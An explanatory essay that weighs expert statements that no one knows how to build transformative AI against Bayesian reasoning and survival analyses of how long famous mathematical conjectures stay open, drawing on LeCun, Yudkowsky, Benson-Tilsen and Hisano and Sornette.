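# What the history of long-open problems says about claims that no one knows how to build transformative AI

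## What "no one knows how to build it" claims, and the terms for testing it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change work and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The closely related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Researchers' estimates of when either will arrive range from next year to decades away, and some think nobody can sensibly put a date on it.

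One argument for a distant date is that nobody currently knows how to build transformative AI, so it must be far off. The premise, when an expert asserts it, is a no-known-approach statement. Mathematicians have made such statements about conjectures, and engineers have made them about machines. Some of those problems have since been solved and others are still open, so their history is evidence about whether "far off" follows from "nobody knows how".

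### The statements and the reasons behind them

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs the startup AMI Labs, is probably the best-known sceptic. In April 2026, he told an audience at Brown University that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, would not reach human-level intelligence because they have no "world model", according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A world model, in his sense, is a component that predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. He forecast that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path. He was cautious partly because in 70 years of AI research, "it's always been much harder than we thought". He was still making the case about world models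 in Seoul in October, as Nam reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026).

LeCun also has a numerical argument, which 杨 (2026) sets out in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese report on a recent interview. A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Since the two totals are about equal, the amount of data alone doesn't support that conclusion. The argument also needs the premise that sight provides information about physics and causation that text leaves out.

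Yarrow Bouchard reasons from a list. Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, names six:

- hierarchical planning, or breaking a task into nested subtasks
- continual learning, which goes on after training has ended
- learning from video
- data efficiency, or learning from a handful of examples
- generalization to things unlike the training data
- reliability

In Bouchard's view, LLMs had made no progress on any of these problems, and AGI will take as long as solving them all. Bouchard therefore considers AGI very unlikely within five to ten years. Beyond that, Bouchard thinks it impossible to say whether the wait is 30 years or 120, because nobody can predict basic science. If basic science is that unpredictable, confidence about the next ten years needs separate support, and Bouchard offers only a vague intuition from the pace of research so far.

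Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early days, was more open about the same difficulty. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said no one would yet hire an AI agent like an intern because agents lacked enough intelligence, the ability to work across media and use a computer, and continual learning. He said fixing all this would take "about a decade". Patel asked why it should not be one year or fifty. Karpathy answered that he had watched about 15 years of predictions in the field and how they turned out. The problems seemed to him tractable but difficult, and when he averaged it out, it felt like a decade.

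The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, reported that many scientists think AGI needs a new idea. That idea "could arrive tomorrow", but the industry would then need years to develop it. Those years are the lead time, the gap between the first visible approach that works and the finished solution. An expert who can't say when the idea will come may still know something about the lead time.

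In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote of the necessary algorithms that "No one knows how to do it", and in the same line gave a 60 percent chance that someone would invent them by 2043. They were hopeful because progress was promising and effort was accelerating, but they also noted that some tasks, such as driving and simulating a worm with 302 neurons, had remained unsolved far longer than expected. Their overall estimate of 0.4 percent is the product of ten probabilities, and most of the pessimism comes from the nine factors other than the algorithms, such as computing costs (16 percent) and the supply of chips and power (46 percent). If they had treated the algorithms as certain, the estimate would have risen only to about 0.7 percent.

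These authors broadly agree that something is missing but disagree about what that implies for when transformative AI will arrive. LeCun bases his view of the timing on the history of his field, Karpathy bases his on intuition about the field, and Bouchard makes a claim only about the next ten years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that a problem nobody could solve in 2023 would more likely than not be solved within twenty years.

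### Four claims that people run together

"We can't build AGI" can mean at least four things, and different discoveries would refute them.

A proof of impossibility is the strongest kind of claim. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no procedure with compass and unmarked ruler can trisect every angle, and only a mistake in the proof would refute it. A ruler with two marks on it can trisect any angle, but the proof assumes an unmarked one. None of the sceptics above offers a proof that AGI is impossible.

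An argument that something is impossible in principle rests on premises about what the thing requires, and it fails if a premise is false or if someone produces a counterexample. LeCun's comparison of text with eyesight has this form. So does his remark, reported by Fortune (2026), that he could not imagine building systems that act in the world unless they could predict the consequences of their actions. Both are narrow in scope. The comparison, if sound, rules out human-level AI from text alone, and a single human-level system trained only on text would refute it. It does not apply to systems that learn from video or from a robot's sensors. To rule out AGI altogether, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out, one would have to show that every possible configuration of the technology fails, including those nobody has thought of yet. An expert who asserts that AGI cannot be built at all, with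 or without a proof, is making an impossibility claim, which is much stronger than saying that nobody knows how to build it.

When an expert says that no one knows how to build transformative AI, the claim describes the field at that time. Evidence that a workable approach already existed would refute it, but a discovery the following week would not, because the claim doesn't predict when an approach will be found. The claim is also limited by what the expert has heard about. If laboratories keep their best work secret, an approach may exist without the expert knowing.

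Another claim is that present methods will not suffice. In a May 2025 interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that "just scaling up LLMs" will not produce human-level AI. Fortune (2025) reported that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought something similar. The claim is wrong only if present methods do lead to human-level AI. Reaching AGI in 2028 by a new method would support LeCun's view, so a person can consistently hold it and expect AGI soon. LeCun himself has a candidate for the new method, which AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to develop, so he is not claiming that nobody has any idea what to try.

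The phrase "present methods" is also vague. Developers already add reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), images and software tools to text prediction. A sceptic and an enthusiast could look at the same success in 2030 and disagree about whether present methods had produced it.

### What would count as success

Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term has no precise meaning and refers to no particular imminent technology, and that its definitions shift to suit the people selling it. They cite OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he has no short definition. Recent claims support their complaint. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that he personally thought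 so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test. Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists and there is nothing left to forecast.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, which makes it harder to declare prematurely that it has arrived. It is also, in some respects, a higher bar than human-level intelligence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which used AGI to mean something that could learn nearly all valuable tasks quickly and do them at or below the cost of human labour. They interpreted this as requiring deployment at scale for under $25 an hour, and called it "transformative AGI". By their reading, a machine that was as intelligent as a human and wrote well-cited scientific papers would still not qualify if it needed outsized computing resources to run.

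Even so, people use forecasts of AGI as forecasts of transformative AI. One reason is that software that did nearly any cognitive task cheaply would take over a large part of paid work and research, which is the most obvious route to an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. The other is that forecasting questions often ask about AGI or human-level AI. The contest organisers welcomed entries about transformative AI or human-level AI in place of AGI, because they were interested in the danger from advanced systems, whatever those systems were called.

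Substituting one milestone for another can change the forecast date, so anyone who quotes a date has to say which milestone it refers to. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance to an explosion in AI capabilities before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040. Cheap systems with large gaps in their abilities might also transform an economy before any system met a strict definition of AGI.

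### The statistical vocabulary

When Karpathy estimated a decade, Patel said he had "no prior" on whether continual learning should take 5, 10 or 50 years, meaning he had no starting probability to adjust. The usual way to get one is to count similar cases.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases, called the reference class. It doesn't take into account the details of the present case. If mathematicians publish a list of 100 open problems and 20 of them are solved within ten years, the list is the reference class and the base rate of solution within a decade is 20 percent. Choosing the reference class is often the hard part. AGI could be grouped with famous conjectures, expensive engineering projects or earlier milestones in AI, and these classes may give different base rates.

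The hazard rate is the chance per year that someone solves a problem that is still open. The same idea applies to other events that could happen in any year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, for instance, suppose that a severe economic depression strikes once every 200 years. That is a hazard rate of half a percent a year, or a chance of about 10 percent over 20 years.

The survival function gives the share of problems still unsolved a given number of years after someone posed them. If the hazard stays at 1 percent a year, 99 percent of problems survive the first year, 99 percent of those survive the second, and about 90 percent (0.99^10) survive all of the first ten. The half-life, the time it takes for half the problems to be solved, is 69 years. The mean wait is longer, at 100 years, because a minority of problems last a very long time. Whenever the hazard is constant, the half-life is about 0.69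 times the mean.

| Hazard rate per year | Solved within 2 years | Solved within 10 years | Solved within 30 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 69 years |
| 3% | 6% | 26% | 60% | 23 years |
| 10% | 19% | 65% | 96% | 7 years |

Even a hazard of 10 percent a year, which would be very fast for a famous problem, gives less than a one-in-five chance of a solution within two years. A hazard of 1 percent a year gives about a one-in-four chance over 30 years. Real hazards may rise as more money and people go into the work, or fall as the easier problems are solved and the harder ones remain.

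The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose someone at a bus stop can see one minute's travel down the road and reports that no bus is in sight. If a bus will arrive at a random moment in the next ten minutes, the chance of that report is nine in ten. If no bus will come in that time, the person is certain to report this. The likelihood ratio for "a bus within ten minutes" is 0.9, close enough to 1 that the report should hardly change anyone's mind. For "a bus within one minute", the ratio is zero, so the report rules that hypothesis out.

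An expert who sees no approach to AGI can tell us only about a limited period ahead, and we don't know how long that period is. We also don't know how much the expert's report should lower a listener's estimate of the chance of transformative AI within 2, 10 or 30 years. A listener who had put the chance within ten years at 30 percent might lower it to 28 percent, 15 percent or 1 percent, and the right reduction may well differ from one horizon to the next.

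## How much a statement of ignorance should move a forecast

### "I don't see how to do the thing"

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, gave probably the best-known reason for doubting that "nobody knows how" means "far off". Yudkowsky works on AI safety and thinks AGI could kill everyone, and he was arguing against people who wanted to postpone safety work until AGI looked closer. He says experts who call a technology fifty years away are usually thinking, "Well, I don't see how to do the thing". According to him, experts think this fifty years before the technology exists, and many still think it two years before. He notes that Wilbur Wright expressed deep pessimism about powered flight, and Enrico Fermi about a nuclear chain reaction, two or three years before they themselves succeeded.

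Yudkowsky also argues that progress depends on the people who know most, while average researchers judge how far off a breakthrough is by what they know themselves. Three months before the first reactor ran, Fermi could see how to build it, but a physicist outside the project would probably still have guessed that it was decades away. Yudkowsky thinks researchers can justify saying "decades" only if they know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to get. People seldom understand a problem that well until they have nearly solved it.

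Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. Their examples were a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them and a score of 80 to 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, scores on Winograd schemas jumped unexpectedly but stayed below 80 percent, so that forecast had not yet failed when Yudkowsky wrote about it. He concluded from the silence that the panellists were not basing their confidence about the long run on any model of progress.

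If Yudkowsky is right that experts say "I don't see how" just as often two years before success as fifty years before, the likelihood ratio between those two dates is 1, and the statement shouldn't change anyone's odds between them. It is then no evidence for a distant date or for a near one. Yudkowsky accepts that it doesn't support a near date, and points out that people were saying "fifty years" sixty years ago too. His examples couldn't show more than this, because he took them from inventions that worked.

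By his own account, though, the ratio isn't 1 at every distance from the event. Fermi stopped being pessimistic some time before the reactor ran. If he had still seen no way to build one in the autumn of 1942, that would have been strong evidence that no reactor would run by Christmas.

A reader's comment on the essay compares the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls before every roll, including the one that succeeds. Someone who says "about 20 more" each time is right, because a die gives no warning. Research projects often give some warning, at least to the people inside them, so it matters how much of that warning reaches the expert who is speaking.

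Sarah, another commenter, who worked on applications of machine learning, thought that Yudkowsky gave too much weight to hidden knowledge. New papers showed that the field could do less than she expected about as often as they showed it could do more. She wouldn't have expected such an even split if secret research were far ahead of published research. She concluded that seeing no sign of an approach is weak evidence that there isn't one. That seems right, but it leaves open how weak the evidence is.

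### The case that ideas are missing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen shares Yudkowsky's fear of AGI but expects it to arrive later than many others with that fear do. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he put the chance of AGI within roughly 10 to 15 years at 3 to 10 percent, and gave another 40 to 45 percent to the 45 years after that. He presented these numbers as little better than guesses. He expects the first AGI to come from combining a set of ideas about intelligence as significant as gradient descent (the method of small corrections by which neural networks learn) or universal computation. He thinks many of these ideas depend on earlier ones, so hiring more researchers speeds progress only a little. He also believes, though "not super strongly", that some of the ideas are still missing.

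In much of his essay, he argues against the opposite inference, from "I see no obstacle" to "it must be near". He says a bridge holds weight because somebody knew how to make it do so, not just because nothing prevented it. He grants that some things work by default. Animal breeders got results without understanding heredity, and a designer who has made several similar gadgets can expect the next one to work. But breeders and designers start with material that evolution or earlier design has refined, and nobody has built an AGI before.

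Benson-Tilsen is just as wary of the claim that "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning or self-play (training a system by having it play against itself). One version of self-play works, since AlphaZero used it to master board games. But he thinks children's self-play is much richer, and that a version of an idea can be useful without having most of the idea's power.

In 2025 Benson-Tilsen debated AGI timelines with Abram Demski, who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60 percent. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen argued that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas, and that a piece of silicon doesn't contain them by accident, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge by accident. He saw no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of these ideas. He concluded that forecasters should consider themselves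 fairly uninformed about the date and spread their probability over a long period.

Demski answered that researchers who fail can try again as often as they like, so they can deal with shortcomings one at a time, including those nobody has named yet. He added that OpenAI and others had already changed their methods substantially twice, in 2022 by training chatbots on human judgments of their answers, and in 2024 by rewarding chains of reasoning that reached verifiably correct results. He also thought that AI might speed up research before it had every human ability. Benson-Tilsen agreed that it could, but doubted that it would more than double the pace of the research that matters, because that research depends on ideas that come from long struggle and that most researchers never have.

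The step about evidence is the most likely to go out of date. Benson-Tilsen was judging the models of mid-2025 by their poor results on novel problems and their need for large amounts of data, and each new generation has to be judged again. The last step is weaker than it looks because ignorance doesn't fix a time scale. Two forecasters could both call themselves uninformed and still disagree about the next ten years. One who spreads the probability evenly over the next 100 years gives the first ten 10 percent, while one who thinks a wait of 1 to 10 years is as likely as a wait of 10 to 100 years gives them 50 percent.

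Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen can both be right, because they address different questions that a forecast has to answer. Yudkowsky addresses how far to trust someone who sees no approach, while Benson-Tilsen addresses what to believe about missing ideas before hearing anyone's opinion, and how fast people find those ideas.

### A model with two stages

Bayes' rule tells a listener how far to move. In odds form it is:

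odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A 30 percent probability is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of one half would halve the odds to about 0.21, which is a probability of about 18 percent.

The expert's statement is about the present, so the listener needs a way to relate it to a forecast of a date. Suppose the work has two stages. First, somebody has to find an approach, which happens at a hazard rate of a per year. Then somebody has to turn it into a finished solution, which takes m years on average, so the hazard rate of finishing is b = 1/m. Both rates are constant, so both waiting times are exponential.

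If an approach already exists, only the finishing remains, and the chance of a solution within T years is 1 − exp(−bT). If none exists, the problem can still be open after T years for either of two reasons. Perhaps nobody has found an approach, which has probability exp(−aT). Or somebody has found one at some point along the way but hasn't finished, and adding up over all the possible dates of discovery gives a·(exp(−aT) − exp(−bT))/(b − a). Subtract both from 1, and the result is:

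P(solved within T) = 1 − (b·exp(−aT) − a·exp(−bT))/(b − a)

(If a and b happen to be equal, this becomes 1 − (1 + aT)·exp(−aT).)

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let a be 0.05, about the same chance per year as rolling a 1 on the 20-sided die, and let the mean lead time m be two years. Before hearing from anyone, the listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a workable approach already exists, perhaps in a private laboratory or a paper that few people have read.

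A listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an approach exists. The chance of success over two years is 63 percent if one exists and 4 percent if none does, so the listener's overall forecast is about 22 percent. If an expert who is never wrong about such things then says that no approach exists, the forecast falls to 4 percent.

Over ten years, the same statement lowers the chance from 53 percent to 33, and over thirty years only from 83 to 75. If no one has an approach yet, there is almost certainly not enough time to find one and finish the work within two years, but there could be within thirty. So even if the statement is true, it is only weak evidence that the problem will still be open in 2056.

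A late start lowers the chance of success more when the lead time is longer. If m is ten years instead of two, the ten-year chance falls from 30 percent to 15. On these assumptions, a listener who began at 30 percent would be right to halve that figure. The assumptions favor the expert, because they treat the statement as infallible. For the chance to fall to 1 percent with m at ten years, a would have to be about 0.0027, meaning that an approach takes about 370 years to appear on average. So someone who says "certainly not within ten years" needs more evidence than the fact that nobody has an approach today. They need a reason to think that approaches are extremely rare, or that finishing always takes very long.

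The model is crude. Its exponential lead time allows a few projects to finish almost immediately. If every project needed at least five years of building, an infallible statement that no approach exists would reduce the two-year chance to zero. Growing budgets might raise *a* over time, which would increase the thirty-year figures.

AGI may also require several ideas, found one after another, as Benson-Tilsen thinks. He suggested modelling its arrival time with a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe the wait for a fixed number of steps in sequence, each with the same hazard rate. If one idea is missing and the mean wait for it is 20 years, the chance of finding it is 10 percent within two years and 39 percent within ten. If two ideas are missing, with a mean wait of ten years each, the chance of finding both is 2 percent within two years and 26 percent within ten. For the same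 total mean wait, requiring more ideas therefore lowers the chance of early success proportionally more than the chance of later success.

### When the witness can be wrong

Experts can be wrong about whether an approach exists. Suppose they say there is no approach 95 percent of the time when there is none, and 60 percent of the time when there is one. The 60 percent covers experts who haven't heard of the approach and those who have but don't believe it will work.

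The likelihood ratio for "an approach exists" is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. The listener's odds fall from 0.43 to 0.27, so the probability that an approach exists falls from 30 percent to 21. With the two-year lead time, the chance of success within ten years falls from 53 percent to about 47, compared with 33 after the infallible expert's statement.

| Chance of success within | Mean lead time | Before any statement | After an infallible "no approach" | After a fallible "no approach" |
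|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 21% | 4% | 16% |
| 10 years | 2 years | 53% | 33% | 47% |
| 30 years | 2 years | 83% | 75% | 80% |
| 2 years | 10 years | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 years | 10 years | 30% | 15% | 26% |
| 30 years | 10 years | 71% | 60% | 68% |

Yudkowsky's argument about the best-informed people amounts to an argument for raising the 60 percent. An outsider who would be just as likely to say "no approach" whether or not a rival laboratory had one gives the listener no information, so the forecast stays at 53 percent. Someone who knows every serious project, and would miss a workable approach only 5 percent of the time, lowers the forecast to 34 percent, nearly as far as an infallible expert would. Sarah's comment is a reason to place most AI researchers between these two. More experts can add evidence, but a second expert who has read the same papers as the first adds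 less.

A "no approach" statement also moves a forecast less when the listener already doubted that an approach existed, because it can only remove the probability the listener had given to one existing. Someone who had put that probability at 5 percent, perhaps after being persuaded by Benson-Tilsen, would start with a ten-year forecast of 36 percent, and even an infallible expert could lower it only to 33 percent.

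The remaining values, a, m and the experts' error rate, have to come from the record of past problems, because the words "nobody knows how" aren't enough to work them out.

### What follows from failing to think of something

The model treats *a* as known, but a field's long failure to find an approach may also be evidence about *a*. Philosophers of science have studied the closely related question of what people should believe when they have looked hard for an alternative to a theory and found none.

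Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* that a failure to find alternatives to a theory can support it. They had in mind cases like string theory, which experiments can't yet test and which physicists trust partly because nobody has found an alternative. They let Y stand for the unknown number of alternatives that fit the data and the theoretical constraints. Scientists are more likely to find an alternative if Y is large, so a failed search suggests that Y is small. A small Y in turn makes the existing theory more likely to predict correctly.

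Their proof shows that, under a few conditions, failing to find an alternative to a theory always raises the probability that the theory's predictions are correct. A larger number of alternatives must never make one harder to find or make the existing theory more likely to succeed, and in at least one case it must make one easier to find and the theory less likely to succeed. For someone who already knew the number of alternatives, the failed search must not be further evidence about whether the theory is right. The scientist must also think there is some chance that the number is finite.

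The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect, and Dawid and colleagues raise the main difficulty themselves, which is that scientists may have found no alternatives because the problem is too hard for them. In another invented example, there is a 50 percent chance that no alternatives exist and, independently, a 50 percent chance that the problem is hard. If alternatives exist, scientists miss them 10 percent of the time when the problem is easy and 80 percent of the time when it is hard. After a failed search, the chance that no alternatives exist rises to 69 percent, but the chance that the problem is hard also rises, to 62 percent. If the scientists had been 90 percent sure from the start that the problem was hard, the chance that no alternatives exist would have risen only to 58 percent.

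How much support the argument gives therefore depends on what people believed beforehand about the number of alternatives. The philosopher Tushar Menon has objected that it is significant only if those beliefs are implausibly tuned. Dawid answers, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, that the beliefs it needs are plausible in a successful research field. The 2014 paper had already suggested looking at a field's record, because if its theories have repeatedly predicted new results correctly, there were probably few alternatives to them.

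For AGI, the corresponding conclusion from a failed search would be that workable approaches are few or hard to find, either of which would mean a lower a. At least for general intelligence as such, some workable approach must exist because, as Benson-Tilsen remarks, evolution produced it. If a is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.02, and researchers then search for 20 years without success, the probability of the faster rate drops from 50 percent to 17 percent. With a mean lead time of two years, the chance of a solution within the next ten years drops from 34 percent to 21 percent. This sizeable change comes from the length of the search, so a listener who already knew how long people had been trying has no reason to lower the forecast again when an expert says they haven't succeeded.

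Kyle Stanford, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, draws a very different lesson from failed searches. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), he argued that current theories probably have "unconceived alternatives", rivals that fit the existing evidence equally well but that nobody has thought of yet. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, gives the example of mechanics, which went from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and on to contemporary theories. At each stage, the evidence already available also supported the later theories, but scientists hadn't thought of them.

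*Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) recounts how some critics say that this argument recycles older ones against trusting scientific theories. For forecasting, the historical pattern matters whether or not the argument is new. If the pattern holds, scientists normally can't think of alternatives to their theories even when many exist.

The two treatments are compatible. Dawid and colleagues' argument requires a failed search to be somewhat less likely when many alternatives exist. Stanford's history suggests that it is only slightly less likely. If scientists miss existing alternatives 95 percent of the time, a failed search raises the chance that none exist from 50 percent to about 51 percent. An expert's failure to think of an approach to AGI would be similarly weak evidence that there isn't one.

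It would be a mistake to conclude from this that transformative AI will come soon. People can fail for a very long time to think of an alternative that the evidence already supports. Aristotle's physics, for example, lasted for most of two thousand years. Stanford's argument also applies to obstacles, since there may be some that no one has thought of. A participant in the debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski similarly argued that if critics keep finding new shortcomings in LLMs, everyone should expect more that nobody has described yet.

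Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber have replied to Stanford that scientific communities are now much larger and better connected, so they may miss less than they used to. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, thinks they miss more, because professional scientists depend on colleagues for jobs, grants and publication and so are less free to follow their curiosity than gentleman amateurs were. He cites an experiment in which referees were more likely to recommend papers that agreed with their own theoretical views. In another, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above invented studies of unorthodox ones, even though the evidence was equally strong.

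If Stanford is right, this conservatism affects an AI forecast in two opposing ways. Fewer people try unusual ideas, which lowers a and delays success. Experts are also quicker to dismiss unusual approaches that do exist, which makes their "no approach" statements less informative. Peer review may constrain AI research less than it constrains most sciences, since companies and private investors pay for much of the work, including LeCun's alternative to LLMs.

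## Survival analyses of mathematical conjectures

Measuring how fast people solve problems requires cases with dates, and mathematicians have kept better records of these than most. A conjecture is a statement that someone proposes as true without being able to prove it. It usually appears in print in a particular year, and the year of any later proof or refutation is also on record. Three studies have used these dates to estimate how long famous conjectures remain open.

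Two of these analyses applied their results to P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group.

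### Eighteen solved problems

In *New Scientist* of 25 December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland took 18 solved mathematical problems, worked out the distribution of times to solution, and gave P versus NP about a 50 percent chance of being settled by 2024. Hisano and Sornette (2012) recount the argument that followed in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. A reader objected on the magazine's website that the sample contained only solved problems. The following February, a critic named Bolton objected in the magazine that the method assumes stable conditions, although there are now far more mathematicians, with better tools.

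The reader's objection is the more damaging one. If mathematicians had posed 1,000 conjectures fifty years ago, and each had a 1 percent chance per year of being solved, the mean wait for a solution would be 100 years. About 393 would be solved by now, after an average wait of 23 years. If the chance were only 0.1 percent per year, the mean wait would be 1,000 years. About 49 would be solved by now, after an average wait of 25 years. Someone who looked only at the solved conjectures would think in both cases that conjectures last about 25 years.

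Waits look short because nobody can have observed one longer than fifty years. The open conjectures provide only part of the missing information, since we know that each wait exceeds fifty years but not by how much. Statisticians call this censoring. If the hazard rate is constant, they can estimate it by dividing the number of solutions by the total number of years that all the conjectures, solved and unsolved, have spent open. In the first case, that is 393 solutions in about 39,300 years, which gives the correct rate of 1 percent a year.

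Arbesman and Courtland's 18 problems came from different periods, so the error in their estimate may be smaller than this, but it goes in the same direction.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

Dividing solutions by years works only if the hazard is constant. In 1958, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that estimates the survival function without this assumption, updating the estimate at each solution.

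In an invented example of five conjectures, mathematicians solved A after 10 years, C after 40 and E after 90, while B is still open after 20 years and D after 60. At each age when a conjecture was solved, the method counts the conjectures known to have reached that age unsolved and calculates the share that stayed unsolved beyond it. It then multiplies these shares together.

| Age at solution | Conjectures on record as open until then | Share that survive this step | Estimated share still unsolved |
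|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (A) | 5 (A, B, C, D, E) | 4/5 | 80% |
| 40 years (C) | 3 (C, D, E) | 2/3 | 53% |
| 90 years (E) | 1 (E) | 0 | 0% |

The calculation counts B as unsolved at 10 years and leaves it out at 40, because nobody knows yet whether it will stay unsolved that long. Leaving out B and D entirely would have lowered the share unsolved after 40 years from 53 percent to one third. The three solved conjectures took 47 years on average, but dividing the total of 220 years that all five spent open by the three solutions gives a mean of 73 years.

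The final zero appears because the longest wait on record happened to end in a solution. That is a single case, so it doesn't mean that every conjecture is solved within 90 years. The method also assumes that B has the same prospects as any other conjecture that has been open for 20 years. If recent conjectures are harder or easier than old ones, the curve will be wrong.

### Hisano and Sornette's 144 conjectures

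Hisano and Sornette of ETH Zurich wanted a larger sample that included open problems. They started with Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and looked for the year each was stated and, if it had been resolved, the year that happened. They couldn't date 16 of them. Of the other 144, mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open.

They compared how long the solved conjectures took to solve with how long the unsolved ones have been open, instead of using the Kaplan–Meier method. If conjectures had appeared at a steady pace and the hazard were constant, the two distributions would have the same shape, and the ages of the open conjectures would be extra evidence about how long conjectures take to solve.

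The number of conjectures grew by about 2 percent a year, tripling every 55 years. World population grew at nearly the same rate, and Hisano and Sornette used that growth as a rough stand-in for growth in the number of mathematicians.

This growth is their central difficulty. A conjecture that someone solved in 2000 after a 100-year wait must date from 1900, when, at that growth rate, people were posing only about 14 percent as many conjectures a year as in 2000. There are therefore few candidates for a long wait, however hard conjectures are. If f(τ) is the true distribution of waits τ, the distribution in the records is proportional to

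exp(−0.02τ) · f(τ)

so it falls by at least 2 percent for each extra year of waiting even if f hardly falls at all. With a true hazard of 1 percent a year, the recorded waits would average 33 years. With a true hazard of 0.1 percent, they would average 48. The true means differ by a factor of ten, and the recorded ones by less than one and a half.

Hisano and Sornette also concluded that the list was missing many conjectures with waits of between a few years and a few decades, because the curve for the open conjectures lay higher than the formula allows. They dropped all waits and ages under 20 years, which left 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. Both curves then followed the 2 percent limit closely, except for the four longest waits.

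To estimate the true distribution of waits, they simulated artificial conjectures appearing at a growing pace, gave each a random wait, and adjusted the distribution until the results resembled the real curves and the ratio of 42 to 80. With a constant hazard, the best fit was 1 percent a year.

Most of that answer comes from the ratio of solved to open problems. In a collection that grows by 2 percent a year under a constant hazard, this ratio settles at the hazard divided by 0.02. With 42 solved and 80 open problems, the ratio is 0.525, which gives a hazard of 1.05 percent a year. The full set of 60 solved and 84 open gives 1.4 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on which solved conjectures Wikipedia's editors thought worth listing. If they had left out one for each one they included, the true figure would be twice the estimate.

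Hisano and Sornette also tried three other distributions: the lognormal, the inverse Gaussian and the Burr type III, whose long tail allows for some very long waits. They found no significant difference in fit among the four, although curves with thinner tails seemed to fit slightly better. The four sets of fitted values imply very different things about the average conjecture, as this calculation from them shows.

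| Distribution | Mean wait | Chance that a problem open for 41 years is solved in the next 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Burr type III | infinite | 8% |
| Exponential (constant hazard) | 100 years | 10% |
| Lognormal | 137 years | 10% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 72 years | 18% |

The figure of 41 years is the age of P versus NP in 2012, counted from 1971. The data barely constrain the mean wait, because it depends on waits of several centuries, and hardly any of those are on record. The chance that a middle-aged problem will be solved in the next decade is somewhat better constrained, and the highest estimate is about twice the lowest. That chance is more useful for thinking about AI, since few people interested in AI need to know the mean.

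Hisano and Sornette judged the process "too much non-stationary, with too little data and constraints" to support a meaningful conclusion, and changed the title for publication to *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013). They kept the 1 percent figure because it comes from the simplest model they couldn't reject, which is a much weaker endorsement than people imply when they quote the figure alone.

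### The AI Impacts curve

AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI, wanted a starting estimate of how long theoretical problems in AI might take to solve. Its researchers collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports that the Kaplan–Meier curve closely follows an exponential with a half-life of 117 years.

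The last point on the curve, at 750 years, is zero for the same reason as in the example with five conjectures. The researchers left it out of the exponential fit because the spreadsheet function they used takes logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Bergal thought the point looked reasonably consistent with the fitted curve anyway. Another weakness of this kind of fit is that it gives points at very long waits, which each rest on a few conjectures, as much weight as points near the start, which rest on many.

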